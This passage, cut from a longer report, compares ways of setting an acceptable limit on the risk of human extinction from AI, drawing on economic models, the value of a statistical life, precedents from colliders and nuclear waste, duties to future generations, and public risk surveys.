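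All these cutoffs are far looser than the limits in other industries. Even the lowest, 1.9 percent, is about one in 500 a year if the risk is spread over ten years. That is roughly 20 times the British transport limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the loosest of the eight limits in the range test. Developers who want a loose limit could therefore use Jones's calculation to argue that AI's benefits justify it. The argument depends on 10 percent growth that continues indefinitely and reaches everyone. If AI raised growth only to 3 percent, the cutoff with γ at 2 would fall from 4.9 percent to 1.5 percent.

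### A model with much lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)* about an AI system that takes over the world's main decisions. P(doom) is common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In their model, the economy grows by 20 to 30 percent a year if the system's goals fit human flourishing, and everyone dies if they don't. With growth of 30 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the paper's table and discussion support 0.28.) With logarithmic utility the maximum is 45 percent, and with γ at 2 it is 0.001 percent.

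The analysis also covers extinction that comes after the takeover. With γ at 1.5, the planner should accept certain extinction in exchange for rapid growth only if the extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. With logarithmic utility, 42 years is enough. If the risk keeps rising as people get richer, the planner with γ at 1.5 should never adopt the system.

The gap between 0.28 percent and Jones's cutoffs comes mostly from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner do not use a value of a statistical life. They treat death as no worse than living at the minimum consumption needed to survive, so the value of a life depends on how far above that minimum people are. Their published cutoffs fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum. An American consumes about that many dollars a year, so the minimum appears to be about one dollar a year. With γ at 1.5,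 a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or about $17 million at $40,000 of consumption. In Jones's model, it is worth six times a year's consumption.

The last column below repeats their calculation with a year of life worth six times consumption, and leaves their other assumptions unchanged.

| γ | Their highest acceptable risk | Value of a year of life it implies | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
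|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 times consumption | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 times consumption | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 times consumption | 8% |

Without the value of a statistical life (VSL), the model gives answers that differ by a factor of about 39,000, which is more than the 10,000-fold spread in national limits for a single industrial site. With the VSL, the spread is less than eightfold. This is a problem for sceptics who reject figures borrowed from other policies, such as the VSL, because the answers vary more without it.

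### Applying the VSL to extinction

The VSL is itself an anchor, since American agencies adopted their figures for other purposes. Anyone who thinks existing risk limits reflect little more than habit could say the same about the VSL. But the objection has a limited effect on the cutoff, because the VSL only has to be roughly right. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff is 8.7 percent if the VSL is $5 million and 3.4 percent if it is $15 million, so a threefold disagreement about the VSL changes the cutoff by a factor of about 2.6.

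A bigger problem is the size of the risk, because the VSL reflects what people would pay to avoid tiny risks. At the same rate, removing a 4.9 percent chance of death would be worth $490,000, which is more than 12 years of average consumption and more than most people could pay. Jones's curved utility function deals with part of this problem, because each remaining dollar matters more as people give up more money. But the model still treats a 5 percent chance of death as exactly 5,000 times as bad as a one-in-100,000 chance, and the choices used to estimate the VSL don't show whether people agree.

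The Covid-19 pandemic is the nearest thing to a test of whether the value of a statistical life (VSL) applies to large shared risks. In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones notes that Americans lost about 4 percent of GDP in responding to a virus with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, or roughly $1 million per expected death. That is a tenth of the VSL. This is weak evidence that the VSL is too high, because the lost output was not a deliberate payment and the calculation assumes that it prevented all the expected deaths. Jones also says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. But the comparison doesn't support applying the VSL to large shared risks either.

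Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats the certain death of 10 percent of the population as equal to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's risk is the same. He adds that many people feel the two should count differently, which could lead to lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner explain this feeling by pointing out that when individuals die, others can have children and the species continues, but nobody can make up for extinction. People might therefore sensibly accept more risk to themselves than to humanity.

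They answer this problem by arguing that extra aversion to extinction would work like a higher discount rate, and they test many discount rates. That may work for a danger that builds up over time, but it fails for an immediate one. With γ at 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, raising the discount rate from 0.2 to 3 percent increases the acceptable immediate risk from 0.08 to 0.28 percent, so a planner meant to be more averse to extinction would accept a higher risk of it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) examines a related difficulty. In its model, both individual mortality and extinction risk lead people to discount the future, so acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

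### The choice of γ and the people it describes

If AI brings only growth, no assumption in Jones's table matters more than γ. The cutoff is 35 percent with almost logarithmic utility, about 10 percent with γ = 1.5, and 4.9 percent with γ = 2. Economists have estimated γ from people's behaviour, and most of the studies Growiec and Prettner cite put it above 1. These estimates rule out the highest cutoffs but leave a range from about 2 to 10 percent.

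Those studies also do not measure how readily humanity should risk extinction for wealth. The models use the same γ for this as for people's dislike of gambling with their income and their desire for steady consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner call applying γ to extinction "uncharted territory" and say that readers should treat their results with caution. They suggest a more general utility function that would separate attitudes to income risk from the desire for steady consumption, but it would not supply evidence about how much extinction risk to accept.

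Jones gives another reason for preferring a γ above 1. If γ is 1 or less and AI brings infinite consumption, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds "unappealing". Most readers will probably agree. But someone who rejects a value of γ because it permits too much risk already has a view about how much risk is too much, which the model was supposed to provide. Economists use γ above 1 for other reasons too, but part of the justification for the cutoff still comes from judgements about particular cases.

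The cutoff also varies with income. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards, while rich people have less to gain. If AI raises everyone's consumption at the same pace and γ is 2, someone who consumes $40,000 a year should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for someone who consumes $80,000 and 27 percent for someone who consumes $8,000. Most people in the world consume far less than the average American, so a planner who counted them all would arrive at a much looser limit. That limit is justified only if the gains reach them, as the model assumes.

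Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than planners, to make these decisions in practice, and think these people are probably much less averse to risk than most. In his talk, Jones suggested the same about entrepreneurs, which might explain why some accept risks close to the logarithmic result.

### Births, repeated risks and waiting

Jones's model lets AI change the death rate but holds the birth rate fixed. The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) finds this implausible in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, since a technology that doubled lifespans and brought limitless growth would surely affect births too. The post replaces both rates with a single rate of population growth, which AI raises from 1 percent a year to 2 percent. The acceptable risk of extinction is then 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's model. With even faster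 population growth, the planner would accept near-certain extinction, because each extra person counts as much as the last in the model.

To avoid this, harsimony tries two other ways of valuing population, in which each additional person adds less than the one before. One gives an acceptable risk of 36 percent and the other gives 8 percent. The post is informal, and harsimony doesn't claim that any version is correct. But it shows that there is another contestable choice about curvature besides γ. Anyone who includes population growth must also decide how much a larger population is worth, and that decision alone can change the acceptable risk more than sixfold.

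The post also warns against applying a cutoff repeatedly. Jones's cutoff applies once, to the whole risk of adopting AI. If a regulator allowed ten successive models, each with a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 18 percent. To keep the total within a fixed limit over an indefinite series of decisions, the regulator would have to keep reducing the risk it allowed each time.

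All of these cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so a risk can be below the cutoff and still be too high to accept now. Jones acknowledges that waiting for safety research to reduce the risk may be better. On his figures, with γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, adopting AI immediately at a 4 percent risk is better than never adopting it, but waiting ten years is better still if the risk falls below about 2.9 percent. Even if AI would halve the death rate, so that delay leads to many deaths, a planner facing a 25 percent risk should wait ten years if that would bring it below about 23 percent. Part of the reason is that everyone gets ten more years before facing the danger.

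Jones reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who study existential risk in general, find that faster growth may be better because it shortens the period when humanity is advanced enough to be in danger but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Companies and countries also have a reason to hurry that a planner doesn't, since they usually lose ground to rivals if they wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026) examines how to pace AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

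### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI anyway and asks how much a country should spend on making it safer. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 of US GDP per person each year. If the danger comes within 20 years, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, provided the money removes the risk.

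Spending might not reduce the risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how well it would work. In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between zero and 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations.

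In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. That happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. If the main case assumed a risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, for example, any spending would be a waste. The 65 percent is therefore the share of Jones's chosen assumptions under which large spending is worthwhile, not the probability that it is worthwhile. No one has measured how much extinction risk a given sum would remove, so Jones's assumption about that is a guess.

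Growiec and Prettner reach a more extreme answer, calculating that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Unlike their cutoffs, this result depends little on how they value life. Using Jones's figure of six lowers it only to about 80 percent. However, they assume the money would remove the danger completely. Both papers find that even a small chance of extinction can justify spending far more on AI safety than anyone spends now, if the spending reduces the risk.

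Neither paper's spending calculation shows whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Jones's main case, the best policy still leaves a 0.67 percent chance of extinction over ten years, or about one in 1,500 a year. That is nearly seven times the loosest of the eight industrial limits for an accident that kills only 1,000 people. The planner stops spending at this level of risk because the next dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of life. This calculation leaves out the extra weight that British law gives to safety through gross disproportion.

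The main case also counts only people alive today. When Jones adds an equal number of future people, the best amount to spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

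## Deriving a limit from duties to future generations

Jones's spending calculation counted only one future person for each person now alive. If humanity lasts as long as many other species have, there could be thousands for each, and extinction would prevent those lives. Some philosophers and scientists think a limit on extinction risk should count that loss. Counting it can make the limit far stricter than one that protects only the living.

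### How future lives change the limit

The calculation is cost-benefit analysis with an extra term. A project that might cause extinction is acceptable if

p × (N + wF) × v ≤ B

Here p is the probability that the project causes extinction, N is the number of people alive, F is the number who would live later if humanity survived, v is the value of preventing one death, and B is the project's total benefit. The weight w runs from 0, if future lives don't count, to 1, if each counts as much as a present life. The highest acceptable value of p is therefore B ÷ ((N + wF) × v).

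Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that preventing a death is worth $10 million, and that AI would be worth $100,000 to each living person, or $800 trillion in all. If future lives count for nothing, the highest acceptable probability is $800 trillion ÷ $80 quadrillion, or 1 percent. Now suppose that without a catastrophe 100 million people would be born every year for the next 100,000 years, which makes F 10 trillion. If those future lives count fully, the number of lives at stake rises about 1,250-fold, and the highest acceptable probability falls to about one in 125,000.

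The table keeps the benefit fixed and changes only how future lives count.

| How future lives count | Future lives after weighting | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 3.3 billion | 1 in 140 |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 10 billion | 1 in 225 |
| Discounted at 0.1% a year | 100 billion | 1 in 1,350 |
| Fully, for 100,000 years | 10 trillion | 1 in 125,000 |
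| Fully, for a billion years | 100 quadrillion | 1 in 1.25 billion |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 12.5 million, which is more than a hundred times the spread among national limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. A regulator who uses this method to avoid the disagreement among existing limits will face more disagreement, about how long humanity would otherwise last and how much a life in the distant future should count.

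### Compton's three in a million

Compton's limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb is the oldest figure for an acceptable chance of ending humanity. It comes from a magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959, 14 years after the first test. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the calculated chance of destroying the earth was slightly below that limit. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. It also reports that Compton told Buck it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which, taken literally, allows no risk at all.

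No known calculation produced the figure. The Los Alamos analysis concluded that energy losses would make a chain reaction in air impossible, and it gave no probability. In 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about the figure's origin. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, since Compton never corrected Buck. If so, the figure was the risk one physicist would tolerate in a world war, and there is no record of whether he considered future lives in reaching it.

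The episode has still become a model for AI. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, an AI safety campaigner, wanted companies to do safety calculations like those for the first nuclear test before releasing very powerful systems. He calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Making such estimates is sensible, but Compton's example doesn't supply a reasoned limit to compare them with.

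### Kent's limits for collider experiments

Kent's own attempt to set a limit includes a proper derivation. Around 1999, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists thought this impossible on theoretical grounds, and also argued that the Moon and stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. One group concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million and called this a "safe and stringent" bound.

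Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. He guessed that most people would accept fewer than ten or so certain deaths for the sake of the physics. Ten expected deaths correspond to a chance of extinction of about one in 600 million for the whole experiment. Kent acknowledged that the physicists had given an upper bound and that the true risk may well have been zero, but he objected that they had offered the bound as sufficient reassurance. A second group had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the phrase after he criticised it.

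He then derived a yearly limit by comparison with nuclear waste:

1. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board used a yearly risk of one in a million for waste repositories, and Kent assumed that an accident at one would kill about five people.
2. That allows five expected deaths every million years.
3. For an event that kills 6 billion people, the same expected toll requires a yearly probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.
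4. If 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, would otherwise inhabit the Earth for a billion years, extinction also prevents 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times as many as are alive now, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

Kent wanted the actual risk to be well below both figures because people are averse to large losses, and he called his estimate of the future crude. His starting point of one in a million is also open to question. It was the level at which an operator could stop trying to reduce the risk, and the cap on unlikely natural events. The Board's general ceiling was one in 100,000, and starting there would make both of Kent's limits ten times looser. Because he borrowed his starting figure from the British waste rule, anything arbitrary in that rule carries over into his limits, and only the last factor of ten million comes from a duty to future generations.

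Some physicists preferred what Kent calls the asteroid test, which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. That threshold is ten trillion times looser than Kent's strictest limit. Kent replied that a natural danger doesn't justify an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

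He took more seriously the objection that such strict limits would stop progress. He replied that more theoretical work before the collider started could have lowered the bound considerably, and that a society should accept losing some interesting experiments. This reply is persuasive for a single machine whose danger physicists can study in advance. AI developers have no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival that a new kind of system is safe, so more research is much less likely to bring their bounds anywhere near 10⁻¹⁵.

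### Matheny's price for preventing extinction

People sometimes cite Jason Matheny alongside Kent, but he proposed no limit. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he estimated that a system to deflect extinction-level asteroids would cost about $2.50 per life-year saved, less than almost any medical treatment. He assumed that the system would cost $20 billion and that humanity, with a population of 10 billion, might otherwise last 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus*.

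Nearly all of that value lies in the future. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimates that if everyone died tomorrow, the 7.6 billion people then alive would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. That is about 1/65,000 of the future life-years Matheny assumed. If we count only the years lost by people now alive, his asteroid system would cost roughly $160,000 per life-year, which is still below the rough standard of $250,000 implied by the VSL, but not by much.

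Matheny also wrote that even if humanity expected to die out within a generation, ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes this as a more realistic figure than those that count all future lives. The risk of extinction alone can't explain a figure that large. Kent puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid ten kilometres wide at one in 100 million a year, which comes to about 60 expected deaths a year, worth $600 million at $10 million a life. Matheny's figure must also count smaller, more frequent impacts, or assume a much higher value of life.

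### Grounds for the duty

Giving future lives full weight follows most directly from the view that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it. Beckstead, Singer and Wage multiply a risk's probability by how bad the outcome would be, and conclude that even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would be very good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk* that the values at stake are so large that even a small probability of catastrophe could matter greatly. Many people reject two implications of this view. The first is that couples have a reason to have a child whenever the child would probably be happy. The second is that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. The philosopher Derek Parfit named the second implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

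Person-affecting views avoid this by holding that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973 by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view the unborn have no claim to exist, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills, and w is zero. People who will exist can still have a claim not to be harmed, so there can be a stronger objection to an AI system that leaves our descendants poor and powerless than to one that leaves us with no descendants.

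Many people find that hard to accept. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Kent asks nearly the same question to test how much weight a person gives to the future. He didn't think there had been enough debate to say how most people would answer.

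Contractualism, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judges an act by whether it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that people who never exist can't reject anything, so extinction wrongs only the living, by cutting their lives short or by making them suffer from knowing that humanity is ending. Many contractualists also refuse to add up different people's complaints. If they are right, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies gives each person the same complaint as a 1 percent chance that only that person dies. The limit should then apply to individual risk, such as Britain's one in 10,000 a year, and would be no stricter if more people could die.

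Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer, argued in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) that each generation holds the planet in trust for later ones and must pass it on in no worse condition. A trustee who doesn't know how many beneficiaries there will be still shouldn't gamble the whole fund to benefit the present ones. This duty avoids both the strange consequences of adding up possible lives and the indifference of person-affecting views. It supports a strict limit on extinction risk but doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. Trustees must also invest prudently, so a generation that refused every risky technology might fail in its duty too.

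### What nuclear-waste law protects

Governments have acted on a duty to distant generations when deciding where to bury nuclear waste. Kent notes that British guidelines gave people at any future time at least as much protection as people alive now. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a similar principle in 1995, that predicted health effects on later generations should be no greater than those acceptable today.

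The most detailed rules concern Yucca Mountain, the site in Nevada that Congress chose for America's spent nuclear fuel. In 2001 the EPA limited the radiation dose to a highly exposed person living nearby to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. By a common rule of thumb, that dose carries a yearly fatal cancer risk of about one in 130,000. A federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004 because Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had found no scientific basis for a cut-off at that point and had warned that doses might peak much later. In 2008 the EPA extended the rule to a million years, with a limit of 100 millirem a year after the first 10,000.

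The later limit is almost seven times looser, at about one in 20,000 a year, so the EPA didn't treat all generations alike, arguing that forecasts over such periods are too uncertain to support a tighter limit. But 100 millirem is also the most that a licensed US nuclear site may give a member of the public in a year, so people in the distant future would bear no more risk than is already legal for people alive today. Discounting would have protected them far less, because at 3 percent a year, a death 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10⁻¹²⁸ of a death today.

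These rules show that a legislature can bind itself to protect people who will never vote for it. They also avoid the enormous sums in Kent's calculation, because they cap each person's yearly risk and never add up lives across generations. A similar rule for AI might forbid a system that left people in 2200 with a higher yearly risk of catastrophe than people accept now. But the existing rules would be a weak precedent for counting the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, since a dose limit protects only people who exist to receive the dose. The approach also assumes that everyone knows what risk is acceptable today. And the commitment is untested, because the government tried to withdraw its licence application in 2010 and has never opened the site.

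### Whether governments need to count the unborn

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman think governments can justify doing much more to prevent catastrophe without appealing to distant generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they propose measures such as stronger pandemic defences and more AI safety research. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, that prevents 330,000 expected deaths for at most about $1.2 million each. With a VSL of $10 million, the measures would be worthwhile even if they were only an eighth as effective. However, the 0.1-point estimate is a judgement that nobody can check against experience.

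Thornley and Shulman also argue that giving the future full weight would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject this, so a democratic government couldn't use it as a guide. They would add to the ordinary calculation only what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for humanity's future. They think this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as the more demanding one, because the cheapest measures achieve most of the reduction.

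This argument works well for spending but badly for a risk limit. A government that ignores future lives when it spends will still buy the cheap measures, so it loses little. In the example above, a regulator who ignores future lives when setting a limit will allow a 1 percent chance of extinction instead of one in 125,000. Voters who refuse to pay heavy taxes for their distant descendants also might not object to a strict limit on AI companies. They would give up some of AI's benefits, but they might accept that because the limit would protect them too.

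### Discounting

Economists discount the future for several reasons, not all of which apply to lives. Extra money is worth less to people who will be richer, but greater wealth doesn't make a person's survival matter less. People are also impatient about their own futures, but the economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that applying this impatience to other people's futures was ethically indefensible. A better reason is that future people may never exist, because something else may kill everyone first. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate change, discounted future well-being for this reason, but by only 0.1 percent a year.

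*The Paradox of Doom* shows how this last reason works. If each year brings a chance m that a person dies and a chance M that humanity does, a selfish person multiplies the value of each successive year by (1 − m)(1 − M). Someone who cares equally about descendants, in a population of constant size, multiplies it by 1 − M, because births replace the people who die. If M rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, this second person values well-being 50 years from now at about 60 percent of well-being today, down from 95 percent, which weakens the case for slow measures against extinction.

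The paper allows one exception, for a measure that people believe will reduce the danger, since that belief also lowers the discount rate. This exception is large because a limit on AI risk is meant to be such a measure. The paradox is more troubling when people doubt that a limit would work, or when the limit would take decades to have an effect.

The same reasoning loosens the limit when other dangers are high. With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, so 100 million births a year add up to 100 billion expected lives rather than 10 trillion. The acceptable risk from AI is then one in 1,350, as in the table's fourth row. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this point against people who believe both that extinction is likely and that preventing it is enormously valuable. They can answer that the danger is temporary,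 and that humanity could last for millions of years if it survives the next century or two. The strictness of the limit then depends on a forecast of how safe distant centuries will be.

### Futures large enough to outweigh everything else

Without discounting, F can grow until it outweighs every other consideration. RealClearScience reports a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh that values every present and future life at $50,000, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. It would then make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike, over nine times the value of the world economy. This result is absurd partly because of the probability used. The two sums imply a yearly chance of one in 200,000, and Kent's one in 100 million would reduce the spending to $1.5 trillion a year. That is still nearly 2 percent of the world economy for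 a very unlikely event. The method can produce far more extreme results. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a sceptical forum post, gives an example in which each dollar saves about 3 × 10³⁹ lives. The post suggests that such conclusions owe a lot to bias and to a lack of detailed models and empirical evidence.

Possible benefits to a future that large can also outweigh the case for a strict limit. Kent conceded that the collider he discussed might have a tiny chance of leading to a discovery that saves or enables many future lives, and that this chance need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The possibility is much less remote with AI, since a capable system might help prevent pandemics or detect asteroids.

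Even ordinary benefits would raise the acceptable risk if they lasted. The formula at the start of this section includes a benefit from AI of $100,000 for each living person and nothing for anyone born later. If every future person also gained $100,000, the benefit would grow in proportion to the lives at stake, and the highest acceptable risk would be 1 percent regardless of the weight given to future people.

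Later generations would lose much less from a delay than from never having AI at all. Suppose that waiting 50 years would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On the figures used above, the 5 billion people born during the delay would forgo $500 trillion, and the people alive now would forgo up to $800 trillion. The lower risk would save 100 billion expected future lives, worth about $1 quintillion, more than 700 times the combined loss. Bostrom similarly calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Both results depend on giving future lives close to full weight.

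Delaying AI also carries risk if AI would protect humanity from other causes of extinction. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids together had a 0.5 percent chance of causing extinction over the next century, and that AI would halve that chance. A planner who cared above all about humanity's long future should then accept an extinction risk of up to 0.25 percent from AI, if no safer version would arrive in time. That limit is one in 400, about 300 times looser than the limit of one in 125,000 that giving future lives full weight seemed to require.

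## Surveys and public deliberation about acceptable risk

Duties to future generations can support a limit of one in 400 or one in 125,000, depending on forecasts that nobody can check. That is one reason to stop trying to derive the number. On a rival view, the people who would bear a risk are entitled to decide how much of it to accept, and a limit is defensible if they chose it through a fair procedure. Similarly, a government may rule because it won an election, and people who think the voters chose badly still have to obey its laws.

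Regulators can use public opinion as evidence or as a mandate. A survey provides evidence of what people want, much as wages in dangerous jobs help economists estimate the value of a statistical life, but answering a survey does not authorise a policy. A vote can provide a mandate, as can a citizens' panel whose verdict the government has promised to follow. Most of the research treats public opinion as evidence, and it began with a debate over whether to infer people's preferences from their behaviour or ask them directly.

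### Watching people and asking them

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr inferred acceptable risk from people's behavior instead of asking them. He assumed that society, by trial and error, had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. For activities such as hunting, skiing, driving, flying and using electricity, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the yearly benefit in dollars. The risk that people accepted rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be about eight times as dangerous. For the same benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those they could hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply.

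According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Starr also recommended an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, equal to the everyday risks that people normally accept.

Otway and Cohen (1975) reexamined Starr's figures in *Revealed Preferences* and found that the results depended heavily on how an analyst handled the data. The assumption of an optimal balance between risk and benefit is also hard to defend. A man who drives to work on a dangerous road may have no bus to take, and a smoker in 1950 may not have known that cigarettes cause cancer. Their behaviour shows what they put up with, which may be much more than they would accept with better options or information.

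In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what level of risk they would accept. They gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies that included handguns, bicycles and nuclear power. Participants rated either the risk or the benefit of each one, then said how many times safer it would have to be to be acceptable, or how many times riskier it could become and still be acceptable. They also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, can control it, and can think about it calmly or feel dread.

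The participants thought that most current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. Existing risks also showed little relation to benefits, though the levels that participants called acceptable rose with the benefit, as he had claimed. Voluntariness affected how much risk they would accept, but so did control, familiarity and knowledge of the risk. Two underlying dimensions explained most of the variation in the nine ratings. One separated new, involuntary and poorly understood technologies from familiar ones, and the other reflected how likely an accident was to be fatal, often to many people. In later work, Slovic found that the more dread a hazard inspires, the more people want its risks reduced and strictly regulated.

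An AI catastrophe would be new, involuntary, poorly understood and deadly, so these findings suggest that people would tolerate very little risk of one. They don't provide a numerical limit, because participants stated acceptable risk as a multiple of their own ratings. "Ten times safer" therefore meant a tenth of the risk they perceived, not a tenth of the annual deaths. The 76 civic-minded Americans surveyed also don't represent the country, though the same method can be used with a larger sample.

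### What surveys about AI ask

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used a similar method with 1,100 people, who rated statements about what AI might do within ten years. On average they gave AI that supervises people's private lives a risk score of 67 percent, AI that determines warfare 66 percent, and AI that humans can no longer control 57 percent. Surveillance may deserve a high score, but the reason is unlikely to be the number of people it would kill. A regulator can use such ratings to decide which harms to worry about, but not how many expected deaths to allow.

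Other surveys measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, had people estimate the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade or two on a slider from 0 to 100 percent. A separate question offered four choices about the pace of AI progress, from speeding it up to pausing it indefinitely. If someone put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and wanted progress to slow down, a regulator would know that this person finds 5 percent too high, but not whether 1 percent or one in a million would be low enough.

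Estimates of the probability also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average before the discussion began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 expert survey gave an average of 16.2 percent. Part of the gap may be because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced between the two surveys. A government that held open meetings about AI risk would probably attract a similar audience.

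In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, complained that its scenarios did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is a good reason to ask about beliefs, but vague scenarios would be a serious fault in a question meant to set a limit, since people may be much more willing to accept one kind of catastrophe than another.

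### The Australian comparison with aviation

Researchers at the University of Queensland have come closest to asking the public how much AI risk is acceptable. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He puts the risk of death from flying at one in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He estimates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times that based on expert forecasters' predictions, which he compares to five Dreamliners crashing every day, and 30,000 times based on AI experts' predictions. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) identifies the survey as the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, whose technical report dates from November 2025.

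The multiples in Noetel's article seem to compare average deaths per year. The article doesn't include the calculation, but 4,000 times 150 deaths is 600,000 a year, enough to fill about five large airliners a day. The forecasts behind the multiples probably come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, people with strong forecasting records put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2 percent, and AI specialists put it at 12 percent. Noetel cites the same range. The table reconstructs the calculation from the tournament's median answers, counting 8 billion deaths for extinction and 800 million for any lesser catastrophe.

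| | Expert forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance that it kills a tenth or more, but not everyone | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 44 million | 312 million |
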